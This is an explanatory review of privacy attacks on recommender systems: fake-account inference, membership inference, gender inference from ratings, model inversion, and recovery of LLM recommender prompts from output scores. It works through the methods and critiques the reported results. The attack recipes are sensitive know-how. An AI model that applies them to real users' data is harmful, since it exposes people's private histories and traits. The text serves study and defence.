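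However, the number of customers per product matters more than the total number of customers. Netflix had 17,770 films, while Amazon now lists over 300 million products, and many of those must sell so rarely that a single purchase visibly changes the recommendations.

### Fake accounts

An attacker can also create fake accounts to infer a target's purchases. Some recommenders find the few customers most similar to each user and suggest what those customers bought. If several fake accounts copy the target's known purchases, the customers most similar to each will be the other fake accounts and the target, so any new item suggested to them must come from the target's history. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items would be enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users. They report no test of this attack, and most large sites had already moved to comparing items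 instead of people.

Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, tested a fake-account attack on systems that use matrix factorisation. The fake accounts' ratings make the system treat a sensitive item as similar to a few harmless ones. People who liked the sensitive item then start to see the harmless ones among their recommendations, and anyone who sees those recommendations can guess that they liked the sensitive item. Hidano and colleagues call it the first attack to reveal past behaviour, though the untested 2011 scheme would do so too.

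The attack was tested on 1,722 users of the location service Foursquare, 18 of whom had visited a particular hospital. With 86 fake accounts, it identified half of the 18 and nobody else. On a MovieLens sample of 814 people, it identified about a quarter of the 20 who had given five stars to a film tagged "adultery", and about a quarter of the people it identified were not among the 20.

These systems are tiny. The fake accounts made up 5% of users, which would be 50,000 accounts on a site with a million users. An ordinary anomaly detector caught all the fake accounts when they were not designed to blend in. When they were, it caught about 42% of them, but the Foursquare attack then found only 23% of the visitors, at 71% precision. The attacker also has to see the target's recommendations. Hidano and colleagues think this is realistic because people share them on social media, but few people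 share enough of them to make the attack a general threat.

Most research on fake accounts is about *poisoning* attacks, which use the accounts to get products recommended more often rather than to infer purchases. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) both study these attacks.

### Which conditions still hold

The passive attack depends on long public lists that an outsider can collect in bulk and that change soon after a purchase. Bulk collection has become harder. Hunch removed the covariances from its API soon after the study, for unrelated reasons. Amazon's *PA-API 4.0 to 5.0 Mapping*, a guide for developers moving to the newer API, gives only "Check back later for updates!" for the old similar-items lookup, although sales ranks remained available. Amazon has since replaced PA-API 5.0. Google dropped the related-videos lookup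 from YouTube's API in August 2023. Spotify closed its related-artists and recommendations lookups to new apps in 2024 (*Introducing some changes to our Web API*), but apps that already had extended access kept them.

A program can still read ordinary web pages, but those may now show less. Marketplace Pulse's *Everything on Amazon is an Ad*, an undated trade analysis, reports that advertisements have almost entirely replaced Amazon's "also bought" lists and that "Frequently bought together" is the last real recommendation on the product page. That feature shows at most two products. Calandrino and colleagues had suggested shortening the lists as a defence, because one purchase rarely changes the top entries, while the bottom ones change often.

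More frequent updates would help an attacker because fewer purchases occur between snapshots. The researchers suggested that sites could apply changes to rare items only a few times a year, which would also delay the appearance of a book that had suddenly become popular.

If a site personalises its suggestions, an outsider's list may change because of the outsider's own browsing. The target's own list is far more revealing, but an attacker has to obtain it. In *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to infer a person's past clicks from the items a system was currently showing them, and they report a serious leak on two real datasets. Their main concern is companies that guard click histories closely but share recommendation logs between departments. Training such a model presumably requires both the lists and the clicks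 of some people, which an insider is much more likely to have than an outsider.

Newer recommenders also judge similarity from the text of product descriptions. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a system relying only on descriptions is immune to their attack, because a purchase doesn't change a description. But it may leak information in another way. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) found that the numerical summaries language models make of descriptions often reveal which items they represent, and that this can help re-identify a person when combined with a few of their interactions.

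Nobody appears to have repeated the 2011 experiments on a large current site. Recent work on privacy in recommenders has focused on other questions, such as whether a model's training data included a given person. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) still lists the disclosure of preferences through recommendations as one of the field's main privacy problems. The passive attack is probably most practical today on specialist sites that have relatively few users and huge catalogues and show everyone the same public lists, much like LibraryThing in 2011.

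## Membership inference: was this person's data used to train the recommender?

Hunch and LibraryThing exposed their members' choices through public lists. A company can keep such lists and all its customer records private but still let people use a model trained on those records. Membership inference means judging from the model's behaviour whether a given person's data was used to train it.

### Shadow models

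Membership inference began with classifiers, models that sort records into categories and give each category a probability. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained several classifiers on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, then attacked them from outside. One task was to sort customers by shopping style. Each model learned from 10,000 records, each showing which of 600 products a customer had bought.

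Models tend to be more confident about records from their training data. If a model assigns Ana Ruiz's record to a shopping style with 99% confidence, the record may have been in the training data, or it may be typical of that style. To tell which, an attacker has to know how confident such a model normally is about records inside and outside its training data.

The attacker can get this knowledge by training a few "shadow" models on similar data, preferably on the same cloud service as the target model. Because the attacker knows exactly which records went into each shadow model, they can collect its outputs for those records and for others that were left out, label each output "in" or "out", and train another model to tell the two kinds apart. That model then classifies the target model's output for Ana's record.

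The test used equal numbers of members (people in the training data) and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. For the typical shopping style, 94% of the records that the attack labelled as members were members when the target ran on Google's service, and 74% when it ran on Amazon's default settings. The attack missed hardly any members. Against Google, 90% of the records it labelled as members were still correct when the attacker had no real data and trained the shadow models on synthetic records that the target classified confidently.

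Membership inference works mainly because of overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. A Google-trained model of Foursquare users in Bangkok was right about every training record but only 66% of new ones. Later research found that shadow models were not always worth the extra effort, since a simple threshold test in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) came close to their accuracy. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reran the shadow attack on similar shopping data, and only about 67% of the people it flagged were members. The attack flagged a share of members nearly 50 percentage points higher than the share of non-members. If the two groups were the same size, it must have flagged nearly all the members and about half of the non-members.

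Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model links certain purchases to pregnancy, anyone can apply that pattern to a shopper whose data the company never had, so leaving your data out doesn't protect you from this kind of attribute inference. Membership inference measures the additional risk of having been in the data.

### AUC and strict false-alarm limits

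Researchers usually evaluate these attacks by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Suppose an attack gives four members scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The member scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

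AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half the population as members. An attacker who wants to be sure about one person needs a strict cut-off, so many researchers also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of members at that rate. In the small example, the cut-off must be above 0.7 to flag no non-members, and the attack then finds two of the four members.

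### Comparing a person's history with their recommendations

A recommender is harder to attack than a classifier because it normally shows people a ranked list of items without probabilities. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) instead compared a person's history with the system's suggestions, which should resemble that history if the system was trained on it.

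To measure how closely a person's recommendations resemble their history, the attacker applies matrix factorisation to a separate set of ratings, which gives every item a short list of numbers. The attacker averages the lists for the items in the person's history, does the same for the items recommended to them, and subtracts one average from the other. The attacker also trains a shadow recommender and computes the same difference for people known to be in or out of its training data. The attacker then trains a small neural network to tell these two groups apart by their differences and applies it to the target's.

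For example, suppose each film is described by two numbers, and the films Ana has watched average (1, 2). If the system recommends films that average (0.5, 2.5), the distance between the two averages is 0.7. If it recommends blockbusters that average (3.5, 0.5), the distance is 2.9. The smaller distance suggests that Ana was in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of recommender on three public datasets. When the shadow recommender used the same algorithm as the target and similar data, the AUCs were high:

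| Target recommender | Amazon Digital Music | Last.fm | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.998 |
| Latent factor model (matrix factorisation) | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.998 |

The paper's introduction picks out the 0.987, although two results on MovieLens were higher.

The attack was usually less accurate when the attacker didn't know the target's algorithm. On Last.fm, using a neural shadow against an item-based target lowered the AUC to 0.827, from 0.929 according to the paper's introduction or 0.939 according to its results table. On MovieLens, a wrong guess about the algorithm lowered the AUC for the item-based target from 0.998 to 0.931. The introduction reports this as a rise from 0.871, but that starting figure belongs to a different target. The AUC did rise in some cases, all with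 the latent factor model as the target. With a neural shadow, for example, it rose from 0.871 to 0.914 on MovieLens. On Amazon's music data, a neural shadow did about as well as guessing against both of the other algorithms, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.494.

Zhang and colleagues also tried shadow data from a different dataset, such as music ratings to attack a film recommender. An outsider attacking a real company would normally have to do this, because they have no sample of its customers' data. The median AUC across the 54 mismatched pairings was about 0.525, and only three pairings exceeded 0.65, which doesn't support their claim of "strong performances in most cases".

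### The popular-items shortcut

The main criticism of the 2021 experiment is that the attack only had to recognise a list of the most popular items. The researchers recommended only those items to non-members, as a site might do for somebody who has just signed up, while members got recommendations based on their own histories.

Their proposed defence is good evidence for this criticism. It picks the non-members' recommendations at random from a larger set of popular items and leaves the members' recommendations unchanged. With this defence, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.500 and 0.513 against the latent factor model on all three datasets, and from 0.987 to 0.576 against the neural recommender on the music data. If the attack had mainly detected traces of training in the members' recommendations, changing only the non-members' lists would not have weakened it so much. The attack still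 had an AUC of 0.812 against the item-based recommender on the music data.

In *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the shortcut into a simpler attack that needs no shadow model. The attacker opens a new account with no history and notes what the site recommends. If the target's recommendations are closer to the target's own history than to the new account's recommendations, the attacker concludes that the target was in the training data. Across 15 combinations of dataset and recommender, the attack was right for 62 to 99% of people and took about four seconds. On two of the three datasets it never flagged a non-member, which would be expected if non-members got the same recommendations as the new account.

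The shadow-free attack still depends on the site recommending popular items to newcomers, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. It may work on such a site, but it detects that the site is using the person's history to make suggestions. Someone with a long history can still be absent from the training data, for example because they opted out.

### The ratio test

Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater, in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. These recommenders use people's age, gender, occupation and postcode as well as their histories. They give personal suggestions even to someone with no history, so an attacker cannot recognise that person by a list of bestsellers.

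Their attack queries the recommender twice. The first query uses the person's history and attributes, and the second uses the attributes alone. The attacker then calculates

ratio = (distance from the recommendations to the history) / (distance from the recommendations to the attributes-only list)

and calls the person a member if the ratio is below 1. Suppose that the list for a woman of Ana's age and postcode averages (2, 1.5). If Ana's own recommendations average (0.5, 2.5), they are 0.7 from her history and 1.8 from that list, so the ratio is 0.4 and she counts as a member. If they average (2, 1), the distances are 1.4 and 0.5, the ratio is 2.8, and she doesn't. The distance to her history alone differs much less between the two cases, at 0.7 against 1.4, which is all that the 2021 attack would have to go on.

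| | DropoutNet, MovieLens-1M | DropoutNet, MovieLens-100K | Heater, MovieLens-1M | Heater, MovieLens-100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ratio test | 93.4% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy, 2021 attack | 50.0% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, ratio test | 99.8% | 68.9% | 97.8% | 56.1% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, 2021 attack | 24.6% | 21.3% | 25.1% | 3.2% |

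Accuracy alone can mislead, as the table shows. The 2021 attack's accuracy was no better than a coin toss in three of the four cases, but in the first three columns it still found more than 20 times as many members as random guessing at a 1% false positive rate. Its scores helped distinguish members from non-members, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. In the 2024 experiments, too, the same attack often labelled nearly everybody a member. A 2022 refinement did about as well here, finding between 1.3% and 24% of members, though the lowest figure is barely better than chance.

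The ratio test's cut-off of 1 isn't always the best one either. Against DropoutNet on the larger dataset, a cut-off that flags 1% of non-members also flags 99.8% of members, which raises accuracy from 93% to about 99%. But to find that cut-off, an attacker would need to already know whether some people were members.

Besides removing the shortcut, Chi and colleagues gave the older attacks shadow data from a job-recommendation dataset and a shadow model of a different type from the target, so the missing shortcut may not fully explain why those attacks fell to 50%. With that kind of mismatch, the 2021 attack was close to guessing in its original tests, even with the shortcut available. A fairer comparison would have given the older attacks matching film data as well.

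The ratio test also assumes that recommendations for non-members stay close to the attributes-only list. Some sites use a person's recent clicks for every suggestion, whether or not they trained on those clicks. On such sites, a non-member's suggestions could also resemble their history, and the test would wrongly flag them as a member.

### Adding noise as a defence

Chi and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. They added random noise to the members' histories and repeated the attack. The number ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and stricter protection. For DropoutNet on the smaller MovieLens set, the attack's accuracy fell from 91% without noise to 80% at ε = 1, 78% at ε = 0.5 and 51% at ε = 0.1.

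Two of these figures are too high for the protection claimed. If ε limits the effect of a person's whole history, no membership test on equal numbers of members and non-members can be right more often than e^ε / (1 + e^ε), apart from a tiny allowance in most versions of the definition. That limit is 73% at ε = 1, 62% at ε = 0.5 and 52% at ε = 0.1. The attack's accuracy was well above the first two limits, so the noise can't have provided the claimed guarantee. Perhaps it covered the training data but not the copy of each history that the system used to make suggestions.

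The test therefore shows that heavy noise can defeat this attack, but it is a poor guide to how small ε has to be. Chi and colleagues don't report how much the noise harmed the recommendations in this test, and the harm can be severe. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), cites a system in which noise reduced an attack's effectiveness by up to 67% and recommendation accuracy by 65%.

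### Detecting a single rating

All the attacks on recommenders described so far test whether a person's whole history was in the training data. The survey distinguishes these user-level attacks from interaction-level attacks, which test whether a particular rating, click or purchase was. He and colleagues consider interaction-level attacks more serious because they can reveal what somebody did. For example, learning that a patient looked up a treatment for HIV reveals much more than learning that they used a health service.

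Single interactions are also harder to detect. Someone who has rated five Hungarian art films gets a high predicted score for a sixth whether or not they rated it. An early attempt at this attack found about 15% of the true interactions at 5% false positives.

In *RecPS*, He, Gu and Chen (2025) did much better by training about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the data, so each rating is in the training data of about 250 models. Their test checks whether those models are more confident about that user and item than the models that didn't train on the rating. Its AUC was about 0.99 on two Amazon datasets and above 0.9 on MovieLens.

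These results assume much more access than an outsider would have. The test uses the predicted probability for a chosen user and item, which shopping and streaming sites don't normally display, and shadow models trained on data like the company's own. It is intended as a tool for the company to work out which customers and ratings are most exposed. The score for a rating is ln(TPR/FPR) at the most favourable cut-off, where TPR is the share of members correctly identified and FPR is the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members.

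A company could use the scores to decide what to delete. Removing the 5% of users with the highest scores from the Amazon music data made a neural recommender 37% worse at suggesting items that people went on to choose. Removing only the riskiest 70% of those users' ratings made it 16% worse and brought all of their scores below the researchers' danger level. Removing the riskiest users also slightly raised the scores of 10 to 20% of the remaining users.

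### What an attacker gains

The user-level attacks need the target's history and the recommendations they receive. Anyone with both already knows that the person uses the site and what they chose there, so the attack reveals only that the company trained on the data. That is of little use to a stalker or an insurer, but it could be useful to the customer, who can easily get their own history and recommendations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could use the attack as an audit, for instance to check whether a company has respected a request not to use their data.

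Membership is more revealing when the company or hospital selected the training data by some sensitive trait. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that helps set drug doses and was trained on patients with one disease. A person's doctor, employer or relative might have enough of their medical record to run the test without knowing the diagnosis, and a positive result would reveal it.

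Membership inference could also help a linkage attacker find out whether the target's record is in the released sample. If the publisher has released the raw ratings, the attacker can search the file. The test becomes useful when the release is a model, or a file too altered to search reliably. As with the Netflix matches, a positive result is weaker evidence of membership when few of the people tested are members. The table gives the probability that a flagged person is a member, at a 1% false positive rate, for the lowest and highest DropoutNet results on the larger MovieLens set.

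| Share of tested people in the training data | Attack finds 25% of members | Attack finds 99.8% of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8, as in the Netflix Prize | 78% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% |

A good test would nearly settle whether a Netflix subscriber was in the sample. If the same test were applied to the general public to identify a small clinic's customers, it would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flagged. Membership tests are therefore least reliable when membership is most sensitive, unless the attacker already has a reason to suspect someone.

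An attacker who can test single ratings could also work out which films Ana rated by running the test on the whole catalogue. MovieLens-1M has 3,706 films, and its average user has rated 166 of them. If Ana had rated that many, a test that found half of them with a 1% false-positive rate would list about 83 films she had rated and 35 she hadn't. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently accurate membership test can be used to reconstruct training data from a list of candidates. The false-positive rate has to shrink as the list grows, because a 1% rate produces about ten errors for every thousand candidates that weren't in the training data.

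Membership tests can also cover whole datasets. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier work that found LLaMA and OpenAI language models had memorised MovieLens-1M. This is mainly a problem for researchers, since a language model may do well on a film recommendation test because the answers were in its training data. But it also means that withdrawing a ratings file does not remove every copy of the data, just as AOL's deletion of its search logs did not.

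### What nobody has tested on a live service

The test datasets listed in the survey are public benchmarks such as MovieLens, Amazon reviews and Last.fm. In the recommender experiments described here, the researchers also trained the target models themselves, so they knew who was in the training data. An outsider attacking a large streaming service wouldn't know whose data was used, and so couldn't check whether the attack had worked. A company could run the test on its own system, as *RecPS* proposes, but would have little reason to publish a bad result.

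Real services are probably harder to attack than these targets, partly because their lists are often shorter. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of recommendations per person from 100 to 20, the AUC for the item-based recommender on MovieLens fell from 0.998 to 0.764. According to the survey, lists of ten or fewer often give a weak signal. Many sites show about that many at once, although an attacker might collect lists over several visits.

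He and colleagues also question what the existing attacks measure. Two people with similar tastes may get similar suggestions when only one of them was in the training data, and a popular film may turn up on anyone's list. They propose comparing a recommender trained with a particular interaction to one trained without it, while holding constant the person's tastes, the item's popularity and the other users' influence. If the attack gives the same answer both times, it was detecting the person's tastes rather than whether the interaction was in the training data.

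Another complication is that many recommenders train partly on randomly sampled items that a person did not choose, treating them as examples of what the person doesn't want. When researchers leave out one of Ana's real ratings to create a non-member case, the training program may sample that film as something she didn't want. This lowers the film's score and makes the attack look better than it is. The survey raises the question of whether current attacks can distinguish real membership from such side effects.

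Other recent attacks try to determine whether two users' friendship was in a social recommender's data, or whether someone's history was in the prompt given to a recommender built on a language model. The friendship attack has a similar ambiguity, since it may reveal that two people are friends without showing that the company trained on the link between them. For those two people, revealing the friendship is probably the more serious disclosure.

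## Model inversion: recovering personal traits and viewing histories from a model

A membership test requires a person's history and reveals only whether a model was trained on it. Many attackers would rather learn something new about the person, such as their gender or the films they have watched. Researchers have studied three ways of doing this, which are easy to confuse because some papers use "model inversion" for more than one of them.

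| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference with a classifier | The person's ratings, plus other people's ratings and traits | A likely trait, such as gender |
| Recovery of a hidden input | The model's output for the person | Part of what went into the model to produce that output |
| Reconstruction of training records | Access to the trained model | Records the model learned from |

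Only reconstruction recovers data from the training set. Model extraction sounds similar but copies the model. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) had a language model act as a customer who picked items from a recommender's lists, then trained a copy of the recommender on the resulting histories. Those histories are invented, so the attack recovers no real customer's data.

### Predicting gender from film ratings

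A classifier trained on people whose trait is known can guess that trait from someone else's ratings. MovieLens-1M, an older MovieLens release, can serve as training data because it lists the gender, age group, occupation and ZIP code of 6,040 users alongside about a million ratings. The 2023 release has no such columns, but a classifier trained on the older file could guess the gender of its 200,948 users from their ratings of films that appear in both. It would probably make more mistakes than on the older data, since the films people watch have changed.

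MovieLens-1M has 1,709 women and 4,331 men, so without looking at the ratings, the odds that a user is a woman are 0.39 to 1. Suppose that 30% of the women and 10% of the men rated one film, and that 20% of the women and 10% of the men rated another. For a user who rated both, the odds are 3 × 2 = 6 times as high, or 2.4 to 1, which is a 70% chance that the user is a woman. This calculation treats the two films as independent. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, learns the weights of all the films together, which partly corrects for overlapping audiences.

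In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed that a recommender could infer a user's gender from ratings alone, using a fairly small number of other users who had disclosed their gender. Their logistic regression was right for 80.2% of MovieLens-1M users. When Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) repeated the experiment for *BlurM(or)e*, they got 76%, or 81% after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

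Always guessing "man" would be right for 72% of these users, so the classifier improved on that by only about eight points. AUC better measures how well the ratings predict gender, because always guessing "man" scores just 0.5. Weinsberg and colleagues' classifier scored 0.85. A simpler classifier that used only which films a person had rated still scored 0.81, so hiding the star ratings would protect people very little.

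The same group tested other traits in *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013). These are the AUCs for logistic regression on people's full histories:

| Dataset | Trait | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Gender | 0.865 |
| MovieLens | Under 36 or older | 0.906 |
| Flixster (film ratings) | Gender | 0.861 |
| 50 US television shows | Gender | 0.756 |
| 50 US television shows | Democrat or Republican | 0.778 |

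Bhagat and colleagues studied an attack by the recommender's own operator. New users often rate a few films so that the site can learn their tastes, and the operator can choose films that men and women rate differently. The researchers extended matrix factorisation by giving each film one number for men and another for women, which is added to the film's predicted rating. If a new user's ratings fit the women's numbers better than the men's, the program labels the user a woman. With only 20 well-chosen films, its accuracy was reasonably close to that of standard classifiers using everything a person had rated. The recommendations barely got worse, so users would have had trouble noticing the attack.

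The experiment made the task easier by replaying old ratings, so the program could only ask about films the person had already rated. A real site would waste some of its questions on films the user had never seen.

An attacker might be able to infer a user's gender without labelled records. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) found that film ratings closely follow common stereotypes about what men and women like, so someone who knew only the stereotypes could make reasonable guesses. All of these results are about groups, and guesses about individuals are often wrong. But their error rate is known, while it is unknown for the guesses about one IMDb user's politics and religion.

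### Adding ratings to hide gender

Weinsberg and colleagues also proposed a defence that adds made-up ratings, mostly for films that the other gender tends to rate. A man with 100 ratings would get up to ten more. Strucks and colleagues point out that the extra ratings are easy to spot. *Persuasion*, for example, ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings. Their version, BlurM(or)e, stops adding ratings to a film once its total has doubled and deletes some ratings from people who have at least 200.

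The table shows how often logistic regression guessed gender correctly after each treatment. In every case it had learned from unaltered data.

| Extra ratings per person | None | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe, original study | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| BlurMe, repeated in 2019 | 76% | 54% | 15% | 2% |
| BlurMe, repeated with rescaled ratings | 81% | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| BlurM(or)e | 76% | 64% | 36% | 19% |

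The attacker's 2.5% accuracy is close to the worst possible outcome for privacy because, as Strucks and colleagues note, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every guess and be right 97.5% of the time. Their own version has the same weakness and relies on the attacker not noticing the change. Reversing its 19% gives 81%, which is better than the attacker did on the unaltered data.

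The row with rescaled ratings also shows a weakness in the defence. If the attacker divides every rating by five, adding 5% more ratings lowers accuracy only from 81% to 74%, compared with a fall from 76% to 15% without rescaling. The large falls in the other rows therefore depend on a detail of the attacker's method, which the publisher can't control. An attacker could also train on altered records whose owners' genders are known, and learn what the alteration looks like.

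A good defence would leave an attacker no better at guessing a user's gender after seeing the ratings than before. Accuracy alone can't show this when 72% of users are men, so *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women. Always guessing "man" scores 50% on this measure. In the paper's tests of another defence, MovieLens-1M revealed more about gender than a music dataset did, and the results varied a good deal with the method used to choose which items to add or remove.

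In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014) instead proposed a protocol for exchanging ratings between users and the service. They report that it blocked the inference of gender, age and political affiliation, and reduced the accuracy of rating predictions by less than 5%.

Protecting the ratings may not be enough either. In *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*, Slokom (2024) found that recommendation lists also leak users' traits, whether or not the recommender had used them. An attacker who intercepts someone's recommendations can therefore learn their traits without seeing their ratings.

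### Working backwards from a model's output

In the studies above, the attacker trains a classifier to predict the trait. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues showed in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014) that an attacker can sometimes use a model built for another purpose instead. They studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes, age and other details. An attacker who knows the patient's dose and some of these details can run the model with each possible gene variant and see which one fits best. They called this model inversion.

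The attacker fixes everything they know about the patient, x, and tries each possible value v of the unknown attribute. Each value gets the score

score(v) = P(v) × Pr(y | f(x, v))

P(v) is the share of the population with value v, f(x, v) is the model's output for that value, and y is the true output, which the attacker knows. The last term measures how likely y is, given f(x, v) and the model's usual error. The attacker picks the value with the highest score. If several attributes are unknown, the attacker scores every combination and, for each value of the target attribute, adds up the scores of the combinations that contain it.

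As an invented example, suppose a model sets the weekly dose in milligrams at 50 − 0.2 × age − 10 × the number of copies of a gene variant, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker knows that a patient is 60 and takes 30 mg a week.

| Copies of the variant | Share of population | Model's dose | Fit with 30 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
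| 0 | 50% | 38 mg | 0.28 | 0.139 | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 28 mg | 0.92 | 0.369 | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 18 mg | 0.06 | 0.006 | 1% |

The fit is e^(−(error / 5)² / 2), so an exact match would have a fit of 1. Without the model, the best guess would be no copies, with a 50% chance of being right. With the dose, the best guess becomes one copy, with a 72% chance of being right.

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson and colleagues recovered personal information using the confidence scores that many models return with their answers. From a model trained on a lifestyle survey, they could estimate whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. They also attacked a face recognition model. There are too many possible images to try them all, so their program started with a rough picture and kept adjusting it to make the model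 more confident that it showed a particular person. The result could be recognisable, but it was a composite of what the model associated with that person's name, not one of the training photographs.

The same method should work on a recommender that uses age and gender. An attacker who knew Ana Ruiz's viewing history and could see her suggestions would run the system on that history once as a man and once as a woman, and infer the gender that gave the list closer to hers. Replacing the real training data with synthetic data doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of attack. When Slokom trained classifiers on protected synthetic data, certain inversion attacks became only slightly less successful.

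### Reading a language model's prompt from its scores

Recommenders built on language models give an attacker much more to recover. The system typically writes a prompt containing the user's age, gender and recent favourites, and asks the model whether the user would like a particular film. The model calculates a score for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. These scores depend on the whole prompt, so they contain information about it even when the answer is just "yes" or "no".

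In *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to turn the scores back into the prompt. They wrote 1.5 million training prompts for films, and as many for books, using public ratings that the target had not trained on. The second model generates several prompts, runs each through the recommender, and keeps the one whose scores are closest to the intercepted scores. This resembles Fredrikson's method, except that the unknown value is a paragraph of text.

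They attacked two recommenders, TALLRec and CoLLM. The second of these combines text with patterns in other users' choices.

| | TALLRec, films | TALLRec, books | CoLLM, films | CoLLM, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles recovered | 65% | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Age and gender both correct | 87% | 83% | 50% | 28% |

The headline figures of nearly 65% and 87% are therefore the best of four cases. The program recovered ages and genders from the text of the prompt, rather than inferring them from people's taste in films. The book data apparently had no ages or genders, so the researchers filled in random ones, and the program recovered 83% of them correctly. Ages from 18 to 65 and two genders allow 96 combinations, so guessing would have got about 1% right. This is good evidence that the scores reveal the text of the prompt.

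The results probably also overstate how well the attack works on films. The practice prompts included 96% of the film titles in the test, and a version trained on general text recovered almost nothing. Both sets of film ratings came from MovieLens, so some of the same people may be in both. The attack did much worse on books, where the overlap in titles was 83% and the titles were longer. Its performance also fell by 20 to 24% as the number of titles in the prompt rose from three to eleven.

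The biggest obstacle for an attacker is getting the scores, since a shopper sees only the recommendations. Wang and colleagues argue that someone could easily intercept the scores on their way from the language model to the rest of the recommender. This seems harder for an outsider than they suggest, although a company that rents its model from another firm may well send such data over a network. Users who could see the scores for their own requests would learn how the company writes its prompts, but little about themselves that they didn't already know.

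Another test shows that the leak comes from the prompt, not the recommender's training data. When the researchers spoiled TALLRec's training with random prompts, its recommendations got clearly worse, but the attack still recovered 63% of the titles.

### Other people's histories in the prompt

Some systems also put a few other customers' histories into the prompt, to show the model what good recommendations look like. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can tell if a particular person's history is among those examples.

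To test whether Ana's data is among the examples in a model's prompt, an attacker needs to know her viewing history and some past recommendations to her. One attack is to ask the model for recommendations based on that history and count how many of the past ones reappear. If her example is in the prompt, the model tends to copy from its list of recommendations, so six or more repeats out of ten is a strong sign that it is there. The other attack is to replace some films in her history with very different ones. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably following her example.

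Both attacks worked well on film, book and beauty-product data, and better on newer models than on older ones. Asking the model directly whether it had seen such a user also worked, until the researchers added an instruction not to answer. That instruction and a second model that checked the output weakened the subtler attacks in some cases, but didn't reliably stop them. The 2021 attack, which compares people's histories with their recommendations, was little use here because the model isn't trained on the examples.

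The reported results are the best for each model and attack, and each test compared only 100 members with 100 non-members. The past recommendations came from a separate program, not from the language model. On a real service, the same system may have made both the old list and the new one, so films could reappear because the system is consistent, causing false alarms for people who are not examples.

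### Viewing histories from the training data

The main evidence that language models can repeat rating records from their training data concerns MovieLens-1M, which has been on the web for years. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) gave models a few lines of the dataset as examples and asked them to complete others.

| Model | Film titles | User details | Viewing records |
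|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% |

The figures for titles are believable, since film titles are everywhere online and GPT-4o recovered far more of them than the smallest model. The other two columns are much less convincing. It would be odd for a model 400 times smaller than the largest Llama to have memorised nearly as many user details (gender, age group, occupation and ZIP code) but so few titles. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses or copied from the examples, and the study doesn't report what guessing alone would score.

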